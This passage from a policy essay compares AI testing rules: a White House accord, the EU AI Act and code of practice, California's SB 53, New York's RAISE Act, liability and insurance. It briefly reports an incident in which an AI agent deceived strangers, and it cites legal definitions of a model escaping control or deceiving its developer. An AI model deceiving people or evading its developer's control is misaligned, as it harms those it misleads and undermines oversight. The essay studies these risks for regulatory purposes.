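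The accord has no enforcement mechanism, so a company that ignored it would risk only embarrassment. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and talked of a committee of about ten people to watch over it. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. The accord did have some effect, since OpenAI presented its November agreements with outside evaluators as fulfilling it.

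### What the law requires

Three laws, in the European Union, California and New York, now deal directly with the testing of advanced models, but none gives the general public a right to test them.

| | Who it covers | Duty concerning outside testers | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Must attack the model and document the results; may use insiders or outsiders | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
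| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Must publish how they use outside assessors, and how far outsiders were involved with each new model | $1 million per violation | From 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | From 1 January 2027 |

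The EU law is the only one of the three that makes red-teaming itself compulsory. Article 55 requires "adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale before August 2025. A model that a company uses only internally can fall outside the Act. Unlike AISI and CAISI, the European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model.

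A company can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or they searched early for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. If they found none, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Under the code, 20 working days is a reasonable time for most evaluations, compared with the few days that testers reportedly had at OpenAI in 2025.

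The code also contains something close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues asked for. After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, and may not retaliate legally or technically against them for testing it or publishing the results. The evaluators must avoid disrupting the service, protect users' data and follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these promises, and Meta refused to sign. Companies set the criteria for choosing the evaluators, and the protected work concerns systemic risks, so a nurse checking a model's advice on paracetamol doses would struggle to qualify.

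California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require it to use any. The company may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It also sends the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, but these summaries aren't made public.

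Companies must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. New York will allow 72 hours. California's narrow definition covers loss of control that injures someone, and deception of the developer that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. AISI's incident would probably not have counted, because nobody was hurt and the agent was deceiving strangers rather than its developer.

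California law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. Wrong doses that harmed children one at a time in different towns would not meet that definition. Congress could also override some of these state laws. Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft in June that would do so temporarily, but by the end of September Congress was at an impasse.

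### What a duty does to silence

The size of the penalty affects a company's incentive to comply. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU and $1 million in California. If each authority had a one-in-ten chance of catching a violation, the expected fine at those maximums would be $60 million in the EU and $100,000 in California. The California figure is less than a serious outside test would cost.

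Requiring every company to state whether it has tested can weaken the incentive to test. In the earlier example of six companies, one with a bad private result could stay silent and pass for a company that had never tested. Under a disclosure rule, buyers can see which silent companies are withholding a result, and they will assume the worst. A company that tests can then expect 60 on average, the same as one that doesn't, so it has no reason to pay for a test apart from the value of early repairs. Matthews and Postlewaite found this paradox, and it means that a law like California's works better alongside a duty to test. The EU code requires both testing and disclosure.

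A common rule also deals with the fear of falling behind, which led both companies to limit their tests in the game between Alpha and Beta, but it works only if it binds both. The American measures of 2026 affected companies unevenly, since Fable 5 was offline for two and a half weeks while competitors kept selling their models. RANE also warned that limits on American releases could shift sales to Chinese rivals. The EU Act is fairer in this respect because it applies to any company that sells a model in Europe, wherever the company is based.

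### Putting a price on flaws nobody has looked for

Liability doesn't require a government inspector, because the people harmed bring the case. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes litigation as a growing business risk despite the lack of federal rules. Strict liability would do more than negligence to remove the incentive for companies to stay silent that Polinsky and Shavell described.

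Europe is about to move further towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must still prove a defect, harm and a link between them, but a court can order the company to hand over evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. That gives companies less to gain from keeping their test results private. It is unclear whether the directive covers the Hausa dose. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so a court would have to decide whether the chatbot was defective software or had merely supplied a wrong fact.

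Insurance can turn the distant risk of a large claim into a yearly bill. If an insurer thinks a medical chatbot has a 10% chance each year of causing a $20 million claim, it has to charge at least $2 million a year. If an outside test and the repairs that follow reduce the chance to 4%, the premium can fall to $800,000, and the $1.2 million saving more than pays for a $1 million test. The insurer sees the results in confidence, so the company can get the discount without risking bad publicity.

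Liability insurance works best for moderate, fairly common harms. Anthropic has warned investors that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe, and a company can't lose more than it owns, so no premium will reflect the full cost of a disaster. Insurers' estimates also leave out injuries for which nobody sues, as when a parent in Kano never learns that a chatbot caused her child's illness.

### Auditors, paperwork and small firms

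The quality of compulsory testing depends on the testers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord doesn't define who may carry out its independent assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped to design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules about who qualifies, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial ties before they start, state what they left out and submit to outside quality checks.

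Box-ticking is harder to prevent. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so a vague framework carries the least legal risk. Stelling and colleagues had already found that companies promised very little in their frameworks, and a penalty for broken promises gives lawyers a reason to remove the few firm ones. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting minimum tests themselves and changing the questions often enough that companies can't train for them. A new scheme from the American accountants' institute and the certification company AIUC moves towards this by retesting AI agents every quarter.

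Cost is the usual argument against applying these requirements to small firms. If a proper outside evaluation costs $500,000, a company with revenue of $5 million would spend a tenth of it on one, while the cost would be trivial for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Desai warns that rules only large firms can afford to follow would leave gaps in the market. California and New York avoid the cost problem by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from most duties, and the EU code lets smaller signatories ask the Commission's AI Office for help.

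The exemptions make less sense for ordinary mistakes than for catastrophic risk, since few small firms can afford to train a model powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A start-up with ten employees can build a children's health chatbot on somebody else's model and sell it in Nigeria without triggering any of the testing duties in these three laws. A cheaper rule would suit the start-up better, such as requiring a pharmacist to check a few hundred doses the chatbot gives in each language it sells in.
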